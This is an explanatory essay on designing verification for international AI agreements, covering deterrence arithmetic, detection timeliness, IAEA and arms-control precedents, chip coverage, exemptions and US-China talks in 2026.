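# Designing Verification for International AI Agreements: What to Cover, When to Check and What to Reveal

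## What verification is for and what its designers can adjust

Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. States have long used it for missiles and chemical weapons, but for limits on artificial intelligence (AI) it exists so far mainly in proposals. One example illustrates most of the difficulties those proposals face. Two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, called a threshold. Each government must then decide what the other has to show. It can estimate the size of the other's data centres from satellite pictures, but it cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model, running a permitted one or forecasting the weather. The other state could settle the question by opening its machines to foreign engineers, but they would learn a good deal about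 its most valuable technology.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the state or institution that assesses it the Verifier. Under the training limit each state is both, so it will probably have to grant as Prover any right of access that it demands as Verifier. The report assumes that the Prover wants to demonstrate compliance but will also cheat wherever it expects to get away with it.

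### What the checks are for

Checks on the training limit would serve three purposes. They would detect a forbidden run, so that the other side could respond. They would deter such runs, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to start one. They would also give a government that keeps to the limit an official, continuing way to prove it.

Harack and colleagues explain the value of these jobs with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, yet each does best by cheating alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year in which both states keep the limit is worth 3 to each, and a year in which both break it is worth 1. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 5, and the other gets 0. If the game lasts one year, each state does better by cheating. Suppose instead that the game continues each year with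 probability δ, and that the victim abandons the agreement for good as soon as it notices a violation. Permanent compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating that the victim notices after one year is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so compliance is the better choice when δ is at least 0.5. If the victim needs two years to notice, the cheat gets 5 twice, and δ must be at least 0.71. If the victim never notices, no value of δ is high enough. Slow detection therefore weakens the incentive to comply, as does a low chance that the game continues, which is the general point that Harack and colleagues make. They add that detection achieves little unless some penalty follows.

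The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought that covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. By contrast, states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Harack and colleagues suspect that a major AI agreement would also need robust verification, since governments may see a hidden violation as an unacceptable danger.

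In unilateral verification, a state checks compliance without the other's help, by satellite or espionage. Unilateral verification was enough for the naval treaties of the early twentieth century, because nobody could hide a fleet under construction. Nuclear arms control also relied on it until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which brought in inspectors. Cooperative verification requires the Prover to take part, for instance by admitting inspectors or installing monitoring equipment. Unilateral methods are far from enough to verify the training limit. Intelligence services may learn what a rival's data centre is computing, but a government can't count on that continuing, and if it learns of a violation from a spy, it may have to keep quiet to protect the spy. Harack and colleagues therefore give unilateral methods the supporting role of testing whether what the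 Prover says is true and complete.

### Why most proposals check hardware

How developers make and use a model determines what a cooperative check could examine. They create the model by training it, fine-tune it to shape its behaviour in more detail, and then run the finished model to do work, which is called inference. The boundaries between these stages are approximate because techniques change quickly. Every stage uses data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and computing hardware, which for large models means large numbers of specialised chips.

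Data and algorithms are hard to inspect. Anyone can copy a file, so a state that has handed over or deleted one copy will struggle to show that no other exists. Algorithms are also among the things developers most want to hide. Chips are easier to inspect because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. They also come from few sources. According to Harack and colleagues, in 2025 the Dutch firm ASML was the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominated the manufacture of those chips.

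Checking hardware has limits because chips are general-purpose, so a Verifier can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. The Verifier also cannot safely check only the largest sites, because developers can spread training across several data centres. In the worst case, a state could split one forbidden run into a thousand small jobs that each look harmless. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such splitting reduces efficiency only slightly, reasoning that a scheme that works under this assumption will also work if splitting turns out to be less efficient.

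### Proving that something is absent

Under the training limit, each state must show that it has no secret training run. This is harder than showing that it has a certain AI capability, which it could simply demonstrate. To show that it has no secret run, the state must account for every place where one could be happening, including places the Verifier doesn't know about.

Arms-control practice eases the problem by using declarations, which are formal statements by a party of its sites, hardware or activities. A declaration gives the other side a list of specific claims to test instead of an open-ended search. It also makes concealment riskier, because finding one undeclared site shows that the declaration is false. The Verifier still has to look for what the list leaves out, and its unilateral methods are useful for this.

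Another advantage of chips is that a state has a limited number of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state owns a million AI chips and that the Verifier can confirm the total from production and import records. If the Verifier can fully account for the work of 950,000, any hidden work must run on the remaining 50,000. This limits the size of any secret training run, though it doesn't prove that none exists, and that may be all the Verifier needs to check a limit on *large* runs.

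The argument depends on an accurate total, so it fails if a state manufactures chips in secret, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge. They think some estimate is still possible in that case, because the money and skilled people a country uses for known chip production are not available for hidden production. This gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

### The transparency-security trade-off

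Such a complete accounting would be valuable to the Verifier but could be dangerous to the Prover. Harack and colleagues draw this problem from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but what it reveals may also help a rival harm it. An inspector who visits a military base to count nuclear weapons may also learn about the base's capabilities and weak points. If the Verifier needs more access than the Prover can safely allow, the two can't reach an agreement, even though both might prefer a working one to a race.

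The trade-off is usually more severe when the information is more sensitive. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose how the security apparatus protecting his regime worked, which foreign powers could then use to attack it. The trade-off also depends on how much the check reveals beyond the point at issue. Effective verification of the Biological Weapons Convention would have required gathering information across the civilian biotechnology industry, potentially including trade secrets, and this is one of the main reasons the treaty has no verification protocol. There might be no trade-off if a check established compliance and revealed nothing else, or if a rival's intelligence services already knew everything the Prover would disclose in an inspection.

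AI chips show how the two problems conflict. To set a firm upper limit on hidden activity, the Verifier would want to confirm that every chip is at its declared location. But an army that regards its chips as part of its fighting strength will not want a potential enemy to know where they are. This objection is much weaker for ordinary commercial data centres, although Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that companies fear competitors will learn the insights that give them their advantage.

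### Three choices for the designer

Harack and colleagues treat the detection probability that a Verifier requires as a political decision that states must weigh against money, delay and risks to their security. They also name three things that states can vary to reach that probability.

The first is breadth, the range of activities, hardware, sites and actors that the agreement covers. The parties to the training limit could count only the most advanced AI chips, or they could add older generations. They could also include consumer graphics processors, like those in gaming computers, but this would bring in a very large number of devices, most of them of little use for training large models.

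Phasing concerns which stages of a model's life the parties check and when. Compliance with a rule about one stage can often be checked again at another. For example, if an agreement bans certain data from training, the Verifier can test the finished model for abilities it could have acquired only from that data. The parties also bargain over the timetable, because the Verifier generally wants to check soon after the event, so that a violation cannot continue for long, while the Prover often wants its information to age before anyone else examines it.

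Disclosure covers how the parties collect evidence and how much of it they reveal. Suppose the Verifier needs to know whether the records of a training run match what the Prover declared. It could send a human assessor to read them in a guarded room. Or both sides could inspect software beforehand and let it examine the records in a hardware-protected environment that releases only the agreed result, a technique called confidential computing. A Verifier may trust a person more, because a person can follow up on something odd, but the Prover will worry about what that person remembers afterwards. Harack thinks the great advantage of software is that its users can check it line by line to make sure it keeps only what it needs.

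Governments can trade concessions across these choices. One might let a rival check far more of its chips, for example, if each check revealed less. Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because having many adjustable terms makes it more likely that some combination will suit everyone. That seems right, but each adjustable term is also one more thing to negotiate and draft. The verification protocol of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty ran to 500 pages, even though it covered weapons that inspectors could see and count.

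### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

Governments are not yet close to this kind of drafting. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September brought a little more progress. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with its next meeting due in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The list does not provide for verification of either. The White House announced the same two measures, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described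 a dialogue that would cover the testing of models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it involved no commitment to slow AI development.

The lack of verification hardly matters for the dialogue itself, because each government can see whether the other attends. The incident channel is harder to verify because a state can hide an accident, so a firm duty to report would raise the problem of proving that a state had no unreported accidents. No such duty has been made public, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for use of the channel or what each side would tell the other. Both measures look more like what arms-control specialists call confidence-building measures, which can support a verification regime but are not themselves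 meant to be verifiable.

The understanding of November 2026 goes further in substance. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent said that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters story on his remarks, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions "other safeguards" without naming any and describes no means of checking. The scope is also uncertain, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations. A Verifier would need to know which he meant, since the first could include every targeting choice made in the field and the second perhaps a handful of orders a year. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither government had explained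 how the arrangement would work.

It is also an unpromising place to begin. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, such as the training limit, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They rated the prospects for verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons "very limited" in 2025 and still only "limited" after the same five years. A foreign inspector would probably need to see inside the command system to confirm that an officer had made a decision rather than merely approved a machine's proposal, and an army would be very unlikely to allow that.

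## Deciding how much certainty is needed

Before the parties to the training limit can choose between inspectors, sensors and software, they need to decide what size of violation the Verifier should notice, how soon, and with what probability. For example, they might aim for a 90% chance of noticing any secret training run above the threshold within six months. Each figure affects the cost. The Verifier would have to watch more chips to notice much smaller runs, and look more often to notice them within a month.

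No verification regime will provide 100% certainty. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The INF Treaty came fairly close, but that took years of intricate negotiation over a narrow class of missiles. Negotiators therefore need a reason for choosing a particular level of certainty below 100%.

### When cheating stops paying

One reason to choose a particular detection probability is that it is high enough to deter violations. Suppose that, compared with complying, a state gains G from an undetected violation and loses L if the other side detects the violation and responds. If the probability of detection is p, the state's expected gain from violating is (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative when p exceeds G/(G + L), so a state that weighs only these amounts will then comply.

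If G is 3 and L is 1, the detection probability must exceed 0.75. If G is 1 and L is 4, it only needs to exceed 0.2. The same inspections could therefore be enough to deter violations of one agreement but not another. Negotiators can also deter violations by making them less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of an agreement by how much the first state to defect would raise its chance of winning an AI race. It argues that good verification makes a large lead hard to build, which lowers G in the terms used here.

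The condition leaves out a good deal, including uncertainty about penalties. If only half of all detected violations bring a penalty, and a state that escapes one keeps its gain, the required detection probability doubles. In the easier case it rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In the harder case it would rise from 0.75 to 1.5, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so no amount of monitoring would deter that state.

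False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If a compliant state faces a 5% chance of suffering the full loss of 4, the threshold in the easier case rises from 0.2 to 0.24. The political damage could be worse than this small increase suggests. A test with a 1% false alarm rate, applied to 100 independent items a year, has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant state at least once that year.

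Leaders may also misjudge the odds of detection. If the true probability is 0.8 but a leader believes it is 0.5, the leader will cheat in the harder case even though cheating is a bad bet. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear programmes stay peaceful, calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), though it expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect violations. The formula is probably more useful for comparing draft agreements than for producing a number to write into one.

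### Detection against the clock

A longer violation gives the Verifier more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection is 20% each month, the chance over n months is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.74 for six months and 0.93 for twelve. For the state with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, a violation is worth trying only if the chance of detection is below 0.75, so one that pays off within six months is still just worth trying, but one that needs a year is not.

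This arithmetic optimistically assumes that each month's check is independent of the last. Suppose instead that the monthly check has a 40% chance of success in half of all possible hiding places and no chance in the other half. The average is still 20% in the first month, but after a year the Verifier has only a 50% chance of having noticed anything, because repeating the check doesn't help in the second half. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a real case of this problem. The IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on nuclear facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspections were going on.

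The breakout time sets the deadline for detection. In nuclear verification, this is roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon, and Harack and colleagues note that it affects how frequent inspections must be for an agreement to be politically acceptable. For the training limit, the equivalent is the time between starting a forbidden run and gaining something from it that the other side can no longer undo. If that time were three months, the Verifier would need a 37% chance of detection each month, instead of 20%, to reach an overall probability of 0.75 before the deadline.

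Some of that time is needed for the response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an American assessment of the START treaty that treated three matters separately: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan then models two rival countries that pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so the leader must notice and restart its own programme before then. In this example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. The gain from cheating is therefore 0.7 and the loss from discovery 1.5, so the simple condition requires a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan's longer calculation gives the same figure. This is a low requirement,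 equivalent to one detection every 31 months on average, but Gan chose the payoffs only as an illustration.

More worryingly, the 12 months shrink as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing capacity during the pause, doubling it every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started after a year of pause and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. A rule requiring detection within a year would suit the beginning of such a pause, but a year later a Verifier could take ten months to notice a violation, meet the rule and still be too late.

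Faster detection costs more. In Gan's example, by month 19 the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, this happens before month 11. The prospects are worse for close rivals. If the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research, it can catch up in six months from the outset, and the agreement is never worth its cost.

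Faster detection also helps in the repeated game described earlier, where detection after one year required a chance of at least 0.5 that the game would continue for another year. If the victim notices and responds after six months, the same 0.5 threshold applies to each half-year, so the chance of continuing for a whole year only has to be at least 0.25.

### How the IAEA sets its goals

The IAEA has set figures for size, time and probability. Its measure of size is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This amount allows for losses in processing. For time, the agency estimates how long a state would need to convert each material into metal bomb components, assuming that the state already has the necessary plants and has tested its methods. It then sets a timeliness goal, the target time for detecting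 that a significant quantity is missing. The timeliness goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which allowed longer goals for states where the agency had concluded that all nuclear material was declared. The quantities and conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
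| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2022 edition lists 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 as common detection probabilities. Inspectors use them to decide how many items to examine, with a formula explained in a later section. The actual chance of detection can be lower, because an instrument may miss a defective item. The agency generally keeps the false-alarm rate low, giving 1% as an example, whereas in 2001 it usually accepted up to 5%. It has also moved towards setting targets for each country based on the ways that country could obtain bomb material.

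The 0.9 figure applies only to samples from declared stocks, where inspectors know how many items there should be. Nobody can calculate the chance of finding a secret plant in the same way, because it is on no list.

An AI agreement would need its own version of each figure. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools and found that many of them depend on measuring nuclear material. The counterpart to a facility's list of nuclear material would be an inventory of the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rated the feasibility of this as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

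For AI, the natural equivalent of a significant quantity is an amount of training computation, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. The IAEA's figures are stable because they depend on nuclear physics, and the figure for plutonium was eight kilograms in both 2001 and 2022. But the computation needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, and Harack and colleagues assume that it may fall fast. If it halved every year, a hypothetical rate, a limit set in 2026 would be eight times too high by 2029.

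Counting chips instead wouldn't be enough, since ten thousand chips running for ten months can do as much computation as a hundred thousand running for one. It is also uncertain which chips to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that if thousands of networked consumer devices could train models effectively, checks that focus on AI chips would no longer be enough. More fundamentally, the quantity set for plutonium is meant to prevent the building of one bomb, but governments have not agreed on what a quantity for AI should prevent. A limit meant to stop a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen would probably differ from one meant to stop a model that could outthink an entire government.

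A timeliness goal would depend on what the violator already has. A state that must train a model from scratch might need many months. A state that already holds a powerful model, and only has to fine-tune it or run it for a forbidden purpose, might need days, like a state that already holds plutonium metal. Gan's catch-up time could serve as the goal in the first situation, but it changes from month to month and depends on how close the rivals are.

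Negotiators could easily adopt the IAEA's detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, because these are chosen targets. Showing that a regime had achieved them would be much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. A detection rate measured in trials with cooperative participants would be weak evidence of how often a regime would catch such a state, and no AI verification regime has yet faced one.

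### Why states accepted a treaty without inspections

States have sometimes done without any of these figures. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention*. It has no verification protocol. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* gives the usual explanation, which is that the negotiators thought verification unnecessary because they believed the weapons had little military value. Harack and colleagues give some support for this, writing that the United States and Britain judged biological weapons less useful than chemical ones and that President Richard Nixon reportedly remarked, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

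The explanation fits the Americans and the British better than it fits the Soviet Union. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons, which the convention failed to detect, until defectors exposed the programme. A government that saw no value in such weapons is unlikely to have developed them. The Americans and the British may still have been right about the danger to themselves, since their nuclear weapons could deter an attack and the Soviet programme did not decide the Cold War. How much verification a state should demand depends on the harm a violation could do to it, which may be small even when the violator expects to gain.

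Low military value also doesn't explain why the gap lasted. Soon after the convention took effect, genetic engineering led some defence analysts to reconsider how useful the weapons were. If doubts about their usefulness had been the only obstacle, we would expect governments to have added inspections then. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it worried about trade secrets.

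Other accounts suggest further obstacles from the beginning. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons* records that some states considered such weapons inherently difficult to verify. EBSCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972* notes that governments would not open their military facilities to foreign observers during the Cold War. The convention is weak evidence that states will knowingly accept poor verification of something they fear, because some of them did not fear biological weapons much and some probably could not have obtained better verification.

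### How much is enough for AI

The record of nuclear arms control gives some support to the view that imperfect verification can suffice. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals and detecting nuclear tests. Weaker inspections missed secret facilities, but in every known case someone discovered the programme or the state abandoned it before the state had a weapon. However, Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and the record can't include violations that nobody has discovered. Making a bomb is also slow, which gave other countries time to notice what inspectors under the weaker systems had missed. A short AI breakout would leave them much less time.

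Some planners expect cheating to fail partly because a covert project would have to make fast progress as well as stay hidden. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. According to a reader who quoted its estimate in a comment on the group's blog, it put the chance of a covert project doing both at under 10% and concluded that the attempt would not be worth making. The reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway to slow the United States down. That objection seems weak, because China would get the same slowdown by complying and would risk losing it by cheating.

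The deterrence condition suggests a better objection. With a 10% chance of success, a government still gains on average by cheating if the benefit of success is more than nine times the harm from failure. A government might well believe that it is if it expected advanced AI to bring lasting supremacy.

The opposing view is that one undetected violation could be decisive, so making cheating unattractive is not enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that under its proposal the United States could lose its lead in AI and verification could leak sensitive information. It still recommends the agreement, on the grounds that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is more dangerous. If that judgement is right, a successful violation would harm everyone, including the violator, and one leader's miscalculation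 could be enough to cause that harm.

Gan's model shows how far apart the two standards can be. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating no better than complying, but a state that cheats anyway will succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the Verifier would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which the countries in the example would refuse to pay for. The most monitoring they would pay for still gives a cheating state about an even chance of success.

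Even within the model, one successful violation might not be decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader observes a three-year pause. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes work on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The violation is decisive only if the follower can turn its temporary lead into a lasting advantage before that happens, for instance by using it against the leader, and Gan assumes that it can. Nobody has the evidence to confirm or refute this assumption, which affects the required detection probability more than any refinement of the formula.

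When the other side could repair the damage from a violation, such as a modest overrun of a training threshold, a detection probability high enough to deter should be enough. It is not enough for a ban on superintelligence, because the parties also have to consider what happens if deterrence fails. If they put the chance of an attempt at 5%, a regime that only just deters in Gan's example leaves a 3.4% chance of a successful violation, while one that detects 90% of attempts leaves 0.5%. They could get closer to the lower figure by combining independent checks and giving them more time to work. The response window in Gan's model shrinks because computing capacity keeps growing, so an agreement that also froze the stock of AI chips would keep the window from closing.

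## Choosing which activities, hardware and sites are covered

A detection probability applies only to what the agreement covers. Inspectors may have a 90% chance of noticing a forbidden training run in any data centre they can visit, but a state can cheat without risk in one they can't visit. Negotiators decide how much an agreement covers by choosing which activities it limits, which chips and owners it includes, and who is exempt.

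### Which activities

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families. In the first three, states share knowledge, share resources such as chips, or pool resources in a common project. These agreements resemble ones that states have made before and are about as verifiable, provided that a state giving away knowledge or chips can tolerate the risk of misuse. The other two, in which states prepare jointly for AI emergencies or regulate AI development and use, as the training limit does, are much harder to verify.

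Negotiators may have to restrict more than training for a limit on training to work. Developers improve AI both by using more computation and by finding better algorithms, so an agreement that restricts only computation still lets them make progress through algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop work towards superintelligence, drew this conclusion in a draft treaty it published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits training, tracks the production of AI chips and bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or undermine verification.

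Because research leaves little for inspectors to count, MIRI would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. It considers this practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unapproved methods, which would suggest forbidden research. Even so, the Verifier could check the research ban only weakly, because a state could keep fifty researchers quiet more easily than it could hide a hundred thousand chips. MIRI would place few restrictions on running existing models, since controlling this would need more invasive checks. Inspectors must therefore be able to tell training from inference.

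### Which hardware

Once the parties have chosen to limit computation, they must decide which machines are powerful enough to cover. They would start with chips like Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and its faster successors. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and negotiators can use it as a unit for comparing other chips.

Older AI chips are slower but still useful. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is about a third as fast as the H100, so an agreement that excluded 300,000 A100s would leave out the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100s. Older chips are also harder to trace because many have changed hands. But they need more electricity for the same work, so a secret project that relied on them would be slower and easier to notice.

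Consumer graphics cards are the hardest to include. Millions of people own them, and no government is likely to let foreign inspectors into its citizens' homes to count them. The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem by regulating groups of chips instead of particular models. It covers any set of AI chips in one place, or networked together, whose total speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Older hardware reaches the memory limit before the speed limit. Seventeen A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each would exceed the memory limit, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. Around fifty of the best gaming cards of 2022 would also reach it. Few households have fifty, but a large gaming café might, so the negotiators would have to decide whether to inspect such cafés.

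### Whose hardware

The simplest rule makes each state responsible for the chips on its territory, because its police and courts can compel access to them. But a developer can rent computing power in another country over the internet, and if that country is outside the agreement, no party has to declare the chips. A rule based on ownership would miss them too, since the developer doesn't own them.

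The United States has faced this problem with its export controls because Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, as The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule therefore takes account of who uses the chips as well as where they are. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

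An international agreement could combine the two approaches by having each party declare both the chips on its territory and the computing power that its companies and agencies rented abroad. Some chips would then appear in two declarations, which the Verifier could compare. Inspectors would still be unable to visit the rented chips unless the host country agreed to admit them. Taiwan presents a related difficulty, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty with China. MIRI points to a precedent in nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

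### What the unchecked chips could do

Suppose that a state has a million AI chips and that inspectors check 80% of them perfectly. Each of the other 200,000 performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. This is roughly 600 times the largest training run that the MIRI draft would allow. The unchecked chips could complete the largest permitted run in three and a half hours.

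Average coverage is misleading because a violator chooses where to act. Suppose inspectors always check the same 80% of sites. A state that knows which sites these are will use the others for forbidden runs, where its chance of being caught is zero. If inspectors instead choose sites at random, so that each has an 80% chance of a check during the run, average coverage is the same but the state faces an 80% risk wherever it acts. The state in the earlier example, with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, complies only if the detection probability exceeds 0.75, so the random checks would deter it but the fixed ones would not.

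The number of unchecked chips therefore matters more than their share of the total. One chip at this speed supplies about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, which gives the coverage needed to keep a 90-day secret run below a given size:

| Limit on a training run | Unchecked chips that could reach it in 90 days | Share of a million chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 320 | 99.97% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,200 | 99.7% |
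| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 | 96.8% |

MIRI uses the same reasoning to argue against plans that would monitor only newly made chips in the expectation that these will soon outnumber the old ones. If the state's stock doubles and inspectors check every new chip, coverage rises from 80% to 90%, but the 200,000 unchecked chips can still do as much computing as before.

The gap becomes harder to close as coverage grows. Suppose the million chips are in 10 sites with 50,000 each, 100 sites with 3,000 each and 2,000 sites with 100 each. Inspectors can cover 80% of the chips by visiting 110 sites, but they need to visit another 2,000 to cover the rest. Many of these would be universities, hospitals and small companies, and some would be military bases or intelligence offices. A state would find it hard to organise a project across 2,000 sites without somebody revealing it, so scattered chips are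 less worrying than the same number in one building. But negotiators could not rely on this if developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume.

### Exemptions

Governments will ask for exemptions, especially for their armed forces. A blanket exemption for military bases would recreate the data centre that inspectors can't visit. If the state keeps 30,000 chips, 3% of its stock, on exempt bases, they can supply about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is just within a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which a longer run would exceed, and more than 90 times a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

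Negotiators can limit the problem by exempting the work but still counting the chips. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from IAEA inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Under a similar AI rule, an army could take chips from the monitored stock up to an agreed ceiling, and inspectors would count them as they left. The rival would learn how many chips the army had but not where they were. The ceiling would have to be low enough for the rival to tolerate the largest run the chips could support. If that run had to stay below a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling would be a few hundred chips, which few armies would accept.

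Exemptions by subject require closer inspection than a military quota, for which the Verifier only has to count chips. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the treaty's technical body considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. Exempt runs may exceed the normal limit under supervision, so the Verifier must establish that a supposedly medical model is not a general model also trained on medical journals. Negotiators could instead exempt sensitive sites at first and cover them later.

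Governments can also reduce the demand for exemptions by keeping AI chips away from places they want to protect, as Harack and colleagues recommend. The 1991 START treaty similarly forbade the parties to keep long-range missiles at space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with space-launch rockets. MIRI cites this rule to support its advice to house AI chips apart from unrelated computers, though it accepts that the inconvenience may not be worthwhile.

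### A narrow treaty and a tiered one

The INF Treaty shows how much certainty negotiators can get from a narrow scope. It banned all American and Soviet missiles launched from the ground with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. None were permitted after that, so a Verifier who found even one had found a violation. Each country could also station inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. But the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let the parties keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed.

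The right of inspection expired in 2001, and the certainty did not last. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The dispute is weak evidence against narrow scope because it arose after inspections had ended.

A narrow AI agreement would have a weakness that the INF Treaty did not, because ten small data centres may be able to do the work of one large one, whereas two short-range missiles can't combine into a medium-range one. If an agreement covered only sites with more than 100,000 chips, a state could comply fully and still conduct a huge training run across its smaller sites. A narrow scope probably suits AI better when the regulated activity can't move elsewhere, such as when an agreement governs a single jointly owned data centre.

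The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a wider approach, with different levels of scrutiny. Like AI chips, many chemicals that can help make weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. The convention's negotiators sorted these chemicals into three lists called schedules.

Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medicine and research into protection against them. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. States must declare plants that handle more than a set amount each year, which ranges from one kilogram to one tonne depending on the chemical. Regular inspections begin at ten times that amount. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. Plants must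 declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those that produce more than 200 tonnes.

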